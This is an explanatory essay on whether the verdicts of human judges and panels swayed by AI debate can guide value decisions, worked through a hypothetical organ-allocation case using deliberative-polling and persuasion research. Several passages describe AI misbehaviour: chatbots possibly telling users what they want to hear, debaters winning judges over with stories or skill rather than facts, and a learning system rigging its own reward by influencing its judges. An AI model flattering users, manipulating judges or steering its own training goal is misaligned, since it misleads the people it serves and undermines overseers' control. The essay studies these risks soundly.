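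*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, says that a good sample should show what the whole population would think about an issue if it could deliberate under similarly good conditions. Write $p_0$ for the share of the public that favours a policy now, and $p_D$ for the share that would favour it if everyone deliberated. The survey at the start estimates $p_0$, and the survey at the end estimates $p_D$. In the organ case, these are 40% and 55%. If all went well, the panel at the end represents the public as it would be after deliberating. It no longer represents the actual public, and Fishkin doesn't claim that it does.

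Support for a policy can differ widely before and after deliberation. In 2011, when Japan's government was considering replacing the state pension with individual investment funds, support for the change among participants in a deliberative poll fell from 69% to 29%. Many had apparently not realised that they would carry the investment risk. More of them came to support a higher consumption tax to pay for the existing system, and the government eventually took a similar course.

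Fishkin and colleagues report a larger American event from 2021, in which 962 people discussed climate and energy policy online in 104 small groups. A control group of 661 only answered the surveys. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many of these questions, support among Republicans rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more open to new nuclear power stations. The control group's answers to the most divisive questions barely changed, so repeating the survey doesn't explain the shift.

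These results show that deliberation changes what people say they want. Calling the final figure "what the public would think" also assumes that the conditions for deliberation were good, and in an AI debate, two systems trained to win largely set those conditions. The panel's 55% therefore estimates what the public would think after hearing these two systems argue. That estimate deserves much weight only if the debate was fair.

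### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont rejects this use of panels even under excellent conditions. Fishkin had acknowledged that a deliberative poll changes a small sample and leaves the rest of the population largely unchanged. Lafont replied in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that the participants therefore no longer mirror the public when they leave, so a government that makes their conclusions binding is asking everyone else to defer blindly. Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, counts this among the more persuasive criticisms of such panels.

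In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) says that a citizen defers "blindly" if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make herself after thinking it through with the relevant information. Lafont's example is a voter who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin. Deference isn't blind just because the citizen is ignorant of the subject, since someone who knows nothing about kidneys can sensibly follow a patients' group that shares her priorities. It can still be blind when she trusts the panel's competence, because she may think the panel is likely to get the right answer and have no idea whether that answer will fit her values.

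Even a panel that started out as a faithful sample may not speak for the public. If the public disagrees about how much fairness should count, so will a faithful sample, and Lafont argues that citizens have no more reason to think the panel's majority shares their values than to think the minority does. She is troubled by the claim that panel members speak for everyone because they are ordinary citizens. This claim assumes that ordinary citizens all want the same things, an assumption she also sees in populist leaders who claim to embody the people.

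Survey research that Lafont discusses gives her some support. People were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's decision when they thought its members were like them. But when researchers specified the issue, people wanted more than a general likeness. They wanted enough members who shared the trait that mattered for that issue, and they also wanted members from the opposing camp.

Lafont also argues that a citizen can't adopt a verdict as her own without knowing the reasons for it. Suppose she hears only that 55 of 100 panel members back the younger-first rule. She can obey the rule, but she can't fit it in with her other beliefs until she knows whether new facts or new priorities persuaded those members.

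Her practical worry is about citizens who have no view and vote as a panel recommends. She imagines a referendum where they raise a proposal's share of the vote from 65% to 80%. This makes support look much wider than it is, which harms people still campaigning against the proposal.

### Replies to Lafont

Citizens can estimate how likely they are to agree with the panel, which weakens the claim that they defer to it blindly. If 55% of the public would favour the rule after deliberating, a citizen who knows nothing else about herself has a 55% chance of agreeing with the panel's majority. The political theorist Robert Goodin makes a similar point about someone who supports majority rule because, under certain conditions, it gives her what she wants more often than any other decision rule would. Lafont agrees that this person doesn't defer blindly.

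But 55% is a weak reason, and most citizens also know where they stand now. Suppose no supporters on the panel changed sides, so the rise from 40 to 55 came from 15 of the 60 opponents switching. An opponent outside the panel would then have only a one in four chance of being persuaded by the same debate. She could reasonably expect to disagree with the verdict even after hearing everything the panel heard. If the panel had ended at 95%, nearly all of the opponents would have switched, and she would have a strong reason to think she would too.

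Fishkin answers that a government has to follow some majority. The only alternative is usually an ordinary poll, which also leaves out most of the population and mostly records people's impressions of headlines. He compares this to a jury that votes before and after the trial, where nobody would convict on the first vote. The comparison is strong, but it works because people appoint jurors to judge and don't expect them to reflect anyone's current opinion. Jurors also decide what happened, using a standard of proof set by law. The organ panel has to decide how much fairness matters, and the public hasn't given it a standard for that.

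He also denies that the deference has to be blind. When a poll produces a large shift, the organisers can usually identify the reasons, as they could with investment risk in Japan, and citizens can assess those reasons for themselves. The health service could do the same by publishing how much of the panel's shift came from survival figures and how much from new weights. This seems a good answer to Lafont's point about reasons, provided people read the explanation. Fishkin and colleagues caution that, on polarised issues, mere exposure to other people's deliberations may have little effect and can sometimes backfire.

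Their more ambitious reply is to let everyone deliberate. In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday shortly before an election on which the government would pay citizens to meet in their own towns and discuss the issues in small groups. The main obstacle was cost, which Fishkin and colleagues now hope to reduce with an online platform that runs video discussions for about ten people at a time. The software limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who haven't spoken, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and has the group vote on whether it has covered a proposal. The 2021 climate event used this platform, and participants rated it at least as highly as events with human moderators.

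Some evidence suggests that the effects last. A year later, among people who called climate the most important issue for their vote, those who had deliberated were about 10% more likely than the control group to want a Democratic Congress. Among people who still thought climate unimportant, those who had deliberated were 23% less likely to want one. Deliberation appears to have tied people's votes more closely to their views on climate.

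If nearly everyone took part, Lafont's objection would be much weaker, because few people would have to accept a conclusion they had no part in reaching. But if only enthusiasts came, the result would no longer show what the public thinks or would think. Fishkin has long called this a trilemma: political equality, deliberation and mass participation are hard to achieve together. He presents Deliberation Day as a way out of it. He adds that Lafont's own remedy includes very few people. She relies partly on every citizen's right to challenge laws in court, which hardly anyone uses.

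Having everyone deliberate makes the public resemble the panel again by changing the public, whether the panel's own change was good or bad. If the organ debaters had won the panel over with stories about violinists, showing the same debate to the whole country would lead the public to agree with the panel for the same poor reason. It would also leave no one who hadn't seen the debate and could be asked to approve the result.

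### A sample that matches in persuadability

Fishkin's hypothetical claim requires a sample to match the public in more than its starting opinions. Suppose half the public trusts doctors' forecasts of how long patients will live, and the other half is wary of them. Before the debate, 40% of each half favour the younger-first rule. The debate relies heavily on survival figures, so support rises to 65% in the trusting half but only to 45% in the wary half.

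| | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust the forecasts | 40% | 65% |
| People who are wary of them | 40% | 45% |
| Panel of 50 trusting and 50 wary members | 40% | 55% |
| Panel of 80 trusting and 20 wary members | 40% | 61% |

The last two rows are weighted averages:

$$0.5\times65+0.5\times45=55,\qquad 0.8\times65+0.2\times45=61.$$

Both panels match the public perfectly before the debate but no longer match it afterwards. Only the balanced panel shows what the public would think if everyone had watched. The other panel overstates the debate's effect by 6 points, and no one could have predicted this from its opening survey.

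Pollsters usually worry about sampling error, the difference between a sample and the population that arises by chance. For a panel of 100 from a public that is 40% in favour, its typical size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{100}}\approx0.049,$$

or about 5 percentage points. Roughly two thirds of such panels would begin within 5 points of the true figure and 95% within 10. The debate's 15-point shift is three times the typical error, so the service could hardly blame chance for the gap between its panel and the public. Recruiting more people doesn't close the gap. With 10,000 members, sampling error would fall to half a point, but a balanced panel would still end up 15 points away from the public as it is.

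Random selection would rarely produce the lopsided panel. A random 100 would contain about 50 trusting people, give or take 5, and a difference of 5 changes the final result by only about a point. For a panel to contain 80, something has to go wrong with recruitment. The service might have advertised in hospital waiting rooms, or many wary people might have declined an invitation from a health service. If it then checked that 40% of those who accepted were in favour, it would be falsely reassured that the panel was representative.

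If the service knows that trust matters, it can correct the error by giving the trusting and wary groups equal weight, although its estimate for the wary group would be rough with only 20 members. But it may not know to do this, since pollsters routinely balance samples by age, sex, education and party, which may not predict who will find an argument about survival convincing. A developer who trained debaters on a lopsided panel's verdicts would make the problem worse, because the debaters would learn to say whatever persuades trusting people.

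The American climate poll shows how unequally deliberation can move people. Fishkin and colleagues scored each participant from 0 (most favourable to climate action) to 10 on 27 questions that sharply divided the parties. They estimated that, relative to the control group, deliberation moved someone who started at 2 about 0.1 points towards climate action and someone who started at 8 about 1.1 points. A sample with too few sceptics would therefore have understated the change. In this poll, the people who moved most also held different opinions at the start, so matching the sample to the public on initial opinion would also have matched much of its persuadability. Matching on opinion would not help in the organ example, because the two halves look identical until the debate begins.

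When debate moves some people more than others, it also affects whether a citizen has reason to defer to the panel. After hearing the debate, someone in the trusting half would have a 65% chance of agreeing with the panel's majority, and someone in the wary half a 45% chance. A citizen who knows she is in the wary half should expect the verdict to go against her considered view slightly more often than not.

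### Whether AI moves people the way deliberation does

If deliberative polls are a fair guide to what the public would think, they could serve as a standard for AI influence. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested this idea in *DeliberationBench*. They chose this standard because people who disagree about which views an AI system should lead its users towards may still agree on which ways of changing minds are legitimate.

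The study used 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics including taxes, benefits, voting rules, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots. It recruited 4,088 people in the United States through an online platform and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

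The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. Participants opened with an editable message asking the model to help them explore their own views, and the conversations lasted about ten minutes. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their minds. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots.

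For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after AI conversations with the average shift in the earlier poll. The two were positively associated for the political questions ($p=0.02$) and for those about chatbots ($p=0.01$). There was no significant association among people who had talked with a chatbot about travel, so using a chatbot or answering the survey twice doesn't explain the association. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

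The distribution of opinion, however, changed differently after AI conversations than in the deliberative polls. The standard deviation, which measures how far people's ratings typically lie from the average, rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions after AI conversations, but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was statistically significant but not clearly larger than in the travel group ($p=0.07$), so it may not be an effect of discussing the topic. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after AI conversations (a rise of 0.03, $p=0.71$).

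Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which political opponents in a discussion group are less likely to do, but their data can't confirm this. If they are right, AI debate might do better than a single chatbot, because at least one debater would usually argue against what a panel member already believes.

The researchers warn that an AI system could move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means. Suppose the organ debate and a weekend of discussion both raised support by 15 points, but the discussion did so through survival figures and the debate through the violinist. A comparison of averages would rate them as equally good. For similar reasons, Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark. They also note that a model could sometimes influence people for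 the better by departing from the poll, for instance by supplying information the participants lacked.

Their standard also has weaknesses. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and nobody can be wholly neutral in doing that. The polls also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left out subjects such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed. All the participants were American. The health service could still benefit from the method by running a deliberative poll and an AI debate on the same organ question, with separate random samples. A large difference between the results would be a good reason to distrust the debate. Agreement would be mildly reassuring, especially if the same sorts of people had changed their views in both.

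### Who agrees with whom

Averages and standard deviations can't show which people changed their views. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures "opinion mixing", or how much deliberation changes people's positions relative to one another.

Suppose four panel members rate the younger-first rule at 1, 3, 5 and 7. One debate raises each rating by 2 points, to 3, 5, 7 and 9. A different debate would instead have changed the ratings to 5, 3, 9 and 7. The group ends with the same four scores in both cases, so the average and spread are the same too. But in the second case, the member who initially disliked the rule most now rates it higher than the member who started at 3 and didn't move.

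Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, detects this difference. It compares every pair of people and counts how many pairs keep their order and how many reverse it:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

When everyone moves up together, $\tau=1$. In the reshuffled group, four of the six pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so $\tau=(4-2)/6\approx0.33$.

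Goyal and colleagues applied this to two large online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll asked 6,342 people in 32 countries about bullying and harassment in virtual reality, and the 2023 poll asked 1,529 people in four countries about generative AI. Both had control groups who only took the surveys. In 2022, the median $\tau$ across 71 questions was 0.248 among deliberators and 0.296 among controls. In 2023, the median across 44 questions was 0.327 among deliberators and 0.385 among controls. Deliberators reshuffled more than controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023.

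This effect is very consistent but small. The share of reversed pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$, so about 35% of pairs reversed order in the 2022 control group, which did not deliberate, compared with about 38% among deliberators. In 2023, the figures were about 31% and 34%. Most of the reshuffling would have happened without deliberation, because people's answers to such questions are unstable, as the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues also found.

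Deliberation didn't reliably reduce disagreement either. Among controls, disagreement (measured by variance) fell on nearly every question. Among deliberators, it rose on 28 of 71 questions in 2022 but on only 4 of 44 in 2023. So the contrast Hewitt and colleagues found, with deliberation narrowing opinion and AI conversation widening it, may depend on the questions.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that reshuffling is a sign of genuine reconsideration, since people who merely followed the crowd would keep their order. This is plausible, but a moving story that persuaded some people but not others would have the same effect on $\tau$.

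Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause in a third event, a 2021 poll of 617 mostly American students. They used language models to code 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further towards it. On a scale where 0 is opposition and 2 is support, a one-point difference in the average statement went with a 1.6-point difference in how far the group's opinion moved. Among people who said nothing on the topic, the difference was still 1.19 points. The link was stronger where speakers justified their views better, but not where they introduced more new ideas. The researchers conclude that good reasons matter more than novelty, though they acknowledge that the data can't establish causes.

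This finding is less reassuring for the organ panel because of how justification was measured. The model scored a statement highly if it included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a debater who described the 19-year-old violinist would score well. The finding could therefore mean that people respond to good reasons, or that they respond to stories.

Reshuffling doesn't affect Fishkin's claim about the public as a whole. A panel of 100 can go from 40 to 55 in favour because 15 opponents change sides, or because 35 opponents become supporters and 20 supporters become opponents. In both cases, the estimate of what the public would think is 55%.

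The number of people who switch in each direction matters a lot to a citizen who wants to know whether the panel speaks for her. With 15 converts, every supporter stays and only a quarter of opponents switch, so her present opinion is a good guide to where she would end up. With 35 converts and 20 defectors, 58% of the former opponents and half of the former supporters finish in favour, so her present opinion is a poor guide. Oddly, an opponent has more reason to accept the verdict in the second case, because she would probably have come round to it, while a supporter has less reason than she thinks.

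Reshuffling also undermines choosing a proxy by her opening view. The organ judge began at 3, and the health service might have picked her because many people would also say 3. If people who start at 3 scatter widely during a debate, her move to 7 is weak evidence of where the others would have finished. The service would need to see many people who started at 3 go through the debate, and to know whether they were as persuadable as members of the public who would also start there.

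The students' discussions point to another source of error. If a group's final opinion depends on what its members happened to hear, two groups from the same population can reach different opinions. A deliberative poll with 104 small groups averages out much of this variation. A panel of 100 people who all watch one organ debate is more like a single group, however carefully the service selected them. Another debate between the same two systems might have left 48 or 62 of them in favour, and the 5-point sampling error doesn't include this variation between debates.

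## Procedures for using a changed judge's verdict

The health service has to decide what to do with two results, a judge's move from 3 to 7 and a panel's move from 40% to 55%. It can first look into what caused the changes. Seven checks would help, though each leaves something out, and the service has to plan most of them before anyone reads a debate.

### Before and during the debate

The service should start by recording each judge's rating, scores and weights, preferably on two different days, so that it doesn't have to rely on her memory. The record shows how much her judgment changed, but not why.

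Asking judges for a weight can also change their judgment. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people's stated preferences differed depending on whether they chose between options, rated them or put a price on them. A judge who has written down a weight of 0.4 may feel bound to defend it. The service can measure this effect by asking only half of its judges for a weight and comparing the two groups' final ratings.

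The service can ask the judge for a new rating after each statement in the debate. Irving and colleagues suggested this as a test of convergence, because debate isn't working if every new statement still reverses the judge's view at the end. A judge whose ratings run 3, 6, 4, 5.5, 4.8, 5 is converging. If her ratings run 3, 7, 3, 7, 3, 7, she is agreeing with whoever spoke last, and her final 7 means only that the younger-first debater spoke last.

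The ratings also show whether her biggest jump came after the survival table or after the violinist example. But a judge can settle firmly on a view she reached for bad reasons, so convergence is necessary for a usable verdict but far from sufficient.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a cruder version of this check with AI judges, comparing verdicts after the opening statements with verdicts after the full debate. On some programming problems, the verdict changed from correct to incorrect. The researchers examined the judge's instructions as a possible cause, since these included a direction to treat one debater's defence as biased. Simplifying the instructions had little effect on a larger judge model but more on a smaller one. A health service that sees late reversals should likewise check what it told its judges before it blames the debaters.

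### An experiment with stronger and weaker debaters

Ratings may change even in a control group of people who see no debate, because of news reports, second thoughts or the repeated questions. The service can subtract that change from the change among people who did see a debate. The difference is the effect of the whole debate, including the quality of the writing and anything else that came with the arguments.

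The health service can swap which side has the stronger debater to separate the case for a rule from the skill of whoever argues it. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses this design to find out which AI debater is more persuasive. It has the debaters argue both sides of each question and averages the results, because some answers are easier to defend. The service can average its results in the same way to find out how much support the rule gets regardless of who argues for it.

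The service has to run a new debate rather than attach the stronger debater's name to the other side's text. When debaters take turns, each reply depends on the statement before it (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, 2025).

The procedure also needs a debate between equally strong debaters for comparison. Irving and colleagues suggested using two copies of one model and running each debate twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time. When Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, its accuracy depended partly on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first. Even two copies of one model may not be equally matched, because models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold.

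Suppose the service recruits four groups of 100 people, and everyone who sees a debate reads a different one. The figures are invented.

| What the group saw | In favour of the younger-first rule |
|---|---|
| No debate | 40% |
| A debate between equals | 55% |
| The stronger debater arguing for the rule | 70% |
| The stronger debater arguing against it | 35% |

The debate between equals raised support by 15 points. Two groups of this size would differ somewhat by chance, and the standard error of the difference is

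$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{100}+\frac{0.55\times0.45}{100}}\approx0.070,$$

or 7 points. The effect is a little over two standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. The service can fairly conclude that an equal debate increases support, but it has little idea by how much. Groups of 400 would halve the error. Even an exact figure wouldn't show whether people had learned facts or changed their weights, or whether 55% is a better answer than 40%.

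Support for the rule was 70% when its supporters had the more skilled debater and 35% when its opponents did, a difference of more than five standard errors. The average of the two groups, 52.5%, is close to the result of the equal debate, which is some evidence that debate tends to raise support for the rule. But the 35-point effect of skill was more than twice the effect of holding an equal debate. If support falls in proportion to the gap in skill, the rule's opponents would need only a quarter of the advantage tested here to lower support from 55% to 50% and eliminate the majority.

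The stronger debater may have found relevant evidence that the weaker one missed, so the result doesn't show that it manipulated anyone. But the two groups came from the same public and ended up 35 points apart, so at least one of them can't have heard the best case on both sides. The service therefore shouldn't use the verdict of an unequal debate as an estimate of what the public would think. It could also give the weaker debater all the evidence that the stronger one found and run the debates again. If the gap shrank from 35 points to 10, most of the stronger debater's advantage came from finding evidence.

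### After the debate

The service can ask its judges again after a delay. When Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss politics with GPT-4o in 2025, between 36% and 42% of the effect on their views remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with human persuaders, little of the effect remained after five to ten months.

A change that lasts isn't necessarily a good one. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports moral changes in a direction the experimenters had chosen, which were still present after about two weeks among the 47 people who returned. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI system made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that this effect was just as large two weeks later. Most people would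 welcome the second change and worry about the first, but we can't distinguish them with a follow-up survey.

Fading doesn't show that a change was bad either, because the judge may have forgotten the survival figures. The service could remind her of the figures, without repeating the arguments, before asking again. If she returns to 7, her new weights have probably lasted. If she gets only to about 5, she has kept her old weights or gone back to them.

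Using new judges prevents changes from building up over many debates. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items more accurately with an AI system's help, but their accuracy on new items without help fell over four weeks. The researchers suspect dependence on the system or fatigue. Experienced debate judges might deteriorate similarly, and the service could test this by showing the same debates to experienced and new judges.

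A single debate can still affect new judges in any way it affects everyone. The debaters have also learned in training what worked on thousands of earlier judges, while each new judge meets them for the first time. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which helps when judges make different mistakes but not when the debaters sway them all in the same direction.

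For the last check, the service shows the reasons that won over the judge to people who haven't seen a debate, and asks whether they would accept a decision made on their behalf for those reasons. Reasons that were persuasive only during the debate may seem weak in writing. For example, few people would accept "one of the patients plays the violin" as grounds for a national rule. The service can use the ratings taken after each statement to identify the winning reasons, and should print the opponent's best reply beside each one.

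But a summary of the winning reasons can also persuade, so people who read it no longer count as unexposed. Suppose 62% approve the rule after reading the summary. The service should then show a different group an equally careful summary of the case for waiting order. If 58% of that group approve waiting order, the first result mostly shows that people agree with well-written summaries.

### When a system can steer what it learns

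All seven checks test for effects on people. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) instead study the system that learns from those people. It acts on what it has learned so far while still learning what its goal should be, and they ask whether its actions can affect which goal it learns.

Write $h$ for the complete record of what the system did and observed, and $P(R\mid h)$ for the probability it then gives to reward function $R$, which scores how well it has done. Averaging the possible reward functions by their probabilities gives $e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$. The learning process is unriggable if, at every stage, the expected result

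$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the system might follow from then on. If the system can shift this expected result by acting differently, the process is riggable.

A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. Let $\mu$ stand for one way the world might be. The process is uninfluenceable if

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Here the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the system doesn't control, and the record just helps the system work out what those facts are.

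Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points, compared with 1 for medicine.

- If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child picks a career by picking a parent.
- If each parent is independently equally likely to say either, the process is unriggable. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence the answer, because when the parents disagree, it depends on which of them the child asked.
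- If both parents would give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking only reveals what that answer is.

A riggable process can lead to wasteful behaviour. If asking the mother loses the child a point under either goal, the child will still ask her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. In a simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", the learner avoided asking either of them and went straight for the money.

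The experiment with four groups in effect tests for rigging. Suppose one randomly chosen judge's verdict sets the system's goal. The probability that the goal is "younger patients first" is 0.70 or 0.35 depending on how well each side argues, so the process is riggable. Competition may keep the probability near 0.55, but only while the debaters are evenly matched.

On questions of fact, part of the problem comes from using a yes-or-no verdict. In the earlier courtroom example, the judge's confidence in the defendant's guilt averaged 0.3 whichever test the prosecutor commissioned, but her conviction rate depended on the test. A system that learned from her verdicts could therefore have rigged the result, while one that learned from her confidence could not. The service can reduce rigging by recording its judges' confidence as well as who won, although real judges handle evidence less perfectly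 than the one in the example.

This doesn't work for weights. If the goal is whatever the judge values at the end, and arguments can change what she values, then the debaters help to set the goal, so the debate can't be uninfluenceable. Her verdict can still be evidence about something the debate doesn't affect.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to construct such a fixed target from any learning process. For example, someone could tell a system to pursue the goal that a person would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the system on. If the system wrote a message itself, it would learn nothing about that goal. The health service might use as its target what the public would conclude after a weekend of discussion without any AI system. It would have to hold some of these weekends with random samples of the public, and give weight to AI debate verdicts only to the extent that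 they predicted the results.

Somebody still has to choose the imagined alternative. In the simulation, the child asked the mother by default, so her answer counted as correct by definition. If the service imagined no discussion at all, it would return to the original judge's 3. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so a service that wants to correct its system later has to give up some of this protection.

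### Four uses of the verdict

The service can accept the changed verdict, discount it, treat it as evidence that the question is uncertain, or return the question to the people it represents.

Accepting the verdict makes sense when most of the change came from accurate facts, swapping the debaters makes little difference, and the judge still holds the new view after a delay. In the invented experiment, swapping the debaters makes a very large difference, so accepting the verdict would be hard to defend.

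The simplest discount is a fixed one. The service could count half of the judge's move, for example, and record a 5 instead of a 7. This shrinks good changes as much as bad ones, and a debater still gains by pushing harder, since moving the judge to 10 would raise the recorded verdict to 6.5. Discounting by cause is better because it keeps what the judge learned and sets aside the change in her weights. The result here is also a 5, but only by coincidence. This method requires the service to separate beliefs from weights, and it discards every change in weights, including any that were moral progress.

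Treating the verdict as evidence of uncertainty keeps more information. The service could train its system on the whole range, from 35% to 70%, to teach it that informed people's support depends heavily on who is arguing. The system could then favour options that are acceptable under either view, such as keeping the waiting list with exceptions for patients who would gain far more years. Kanwal and Tran similarly recommend that the less certain a system is about what a person wants, the more it should preserve her ability to choose later. However, debaters can also create uncertainty deliberately, and one who benefits from the present rule may only have to confuse the judges to keep it.

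Returning the question is the only one of these uses that gives the represented people a direct say. It is slow, and no public could review millions of training debates, so the service would have to reserve it for general rules, such as whether age should count at all. Doctors would keep using the present rule in the meantime, which favors people who support that rule. The public would also need to hear the reasons on each side, and it is difficult to summarize them fairly.

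Given these invented figures, the service should probably return the question to the public and have its system treat the matter as open until they answer. If swapping the debaters had changed support by only 3 points, the case for accepting the verdict would be much stronger.

### The cost of freezing values

A service that distrusted every changed verdict could train its system on the values people recorded at the start and never revise them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied the cost of holding on to past values with a mathematical model and a simulation of 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. In the basic model of one person and one assistant, $V$ is the person's values, $M$ is the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ is the values that would best suit present conditions. They change as follows:

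$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M).$$

The person learns from conditions at rate $w$, while the assistant pulls her back towards its picture of her with strength $\alpha$ and updates that picture at rate $\lambda$. If conditions change steadily, her values settle at a distance behind them proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}.$$

Without the assistant's pull, her lag would be $1/w$, so the assistant multiplies it by $1+\alpha/\lambda$. At the default settings, where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, the lag doubles. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it is six times as long as it would be without the assistant's pull.

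Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. People whose assistants had a weak influence ($\alpha=0.1$) soon adapted. Those whose assistants had a strong influence ($\alpha=0.5$) remained badly adapted but kept using their assistants, because each person and their assistant still agreed.

These results depend partly on how the model works, because its assistant can only pull people towards the past, so it can't help them learn, and one set of values always suits conditions best. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no prescriptive ethical claims. In a society that punished opponents of slavery, accepting slavery might count as adapting well. So although the model explains well how outdated AI systems could hold people back, it can't show that newer values are better.

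In the model, faster updating reduces the lag because the assistant copies the person more quickly. Faster updating would help less if the assistant had caused the change it was copying. Carroll and colleagues note that even periodically retraining a system on people's current preferences may not undo lock-in, because people it has already influenced may ask it to continue.

Freezing values and letting a system shape its own standard are both dangerous, but mistakes in a frozen system are easier to notice. If the public's views change, people can object that the frozen system is out of date, whereas a system that shapes its own standard may change the people who would have objected. This is a reason to freeze the standard for a limited period and revise it on a fixed date, using people who took no part in the debates. Such people may become hard to find as more of the public talks to AI systems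 every day.

### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran don't try to prevent AI systems from changing preferences, which they consider impossible. They propose five limits instead:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values against each other.
- Reflective endorsement: she should still approve of what happened when she looks back.
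- Bounded influence: the system may change her preferences only so far and so fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: it should keep her options open when it doesn't know what she wants.

Reflective endorsement has a familiar weakness, since a judge whose preferences a debater has captured will usually approve of them. Epistemic integrity is easier to apply to debate, because the service can test judges on questions with known answers. Bounded influence is the most novel of the five for this problem. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ the system's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy, such as holding no debate. Kanwal and Tran define the system's influence at time $t$ as

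$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ measures distance. They then require that

$$\Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{at every step}\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_t\Delta_t\le B.$$

$\Delta_t$ is how far the person is from where she would have been, so $\delta_{\max}$ limits the total distance, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. It therefore protects her against a long series of small steps. The cap on total change that the original judge could set for herself gives the same kind of protection, but it is measured from where she started.

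Strangely, a modest lesson that lasts can use up more of the budget $B$ than a large shift that wears off. A debate that raises the judge's weight on life-years by 0.1 for 20 periods uses up $20\times0.1=2$, while one that raises it by 0.4 for only two periods uses up $2\times0.4=0.8$. Yet the larger, temporary shift may be enough for a debater to win the verdict.

The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a debate is equally likely to raise her weight by 0.3 or lower it by 0.3, the average stays at 0.4 and $\Delta_t$ is zero, even though either outcome is a large change. To fix this, the service could measure each possible outcome's distance from the baseline and then average the distances.

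The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran say that for an educational system it might be a human tutor, and that no intervention is a poor baseline when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. They also leave open how large $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$ should be, since choosing them is partly a moral decision. The health service would have to ask the public to make that choice before the debates begin, because debaters could also change people's minds about how much change is acceptable.
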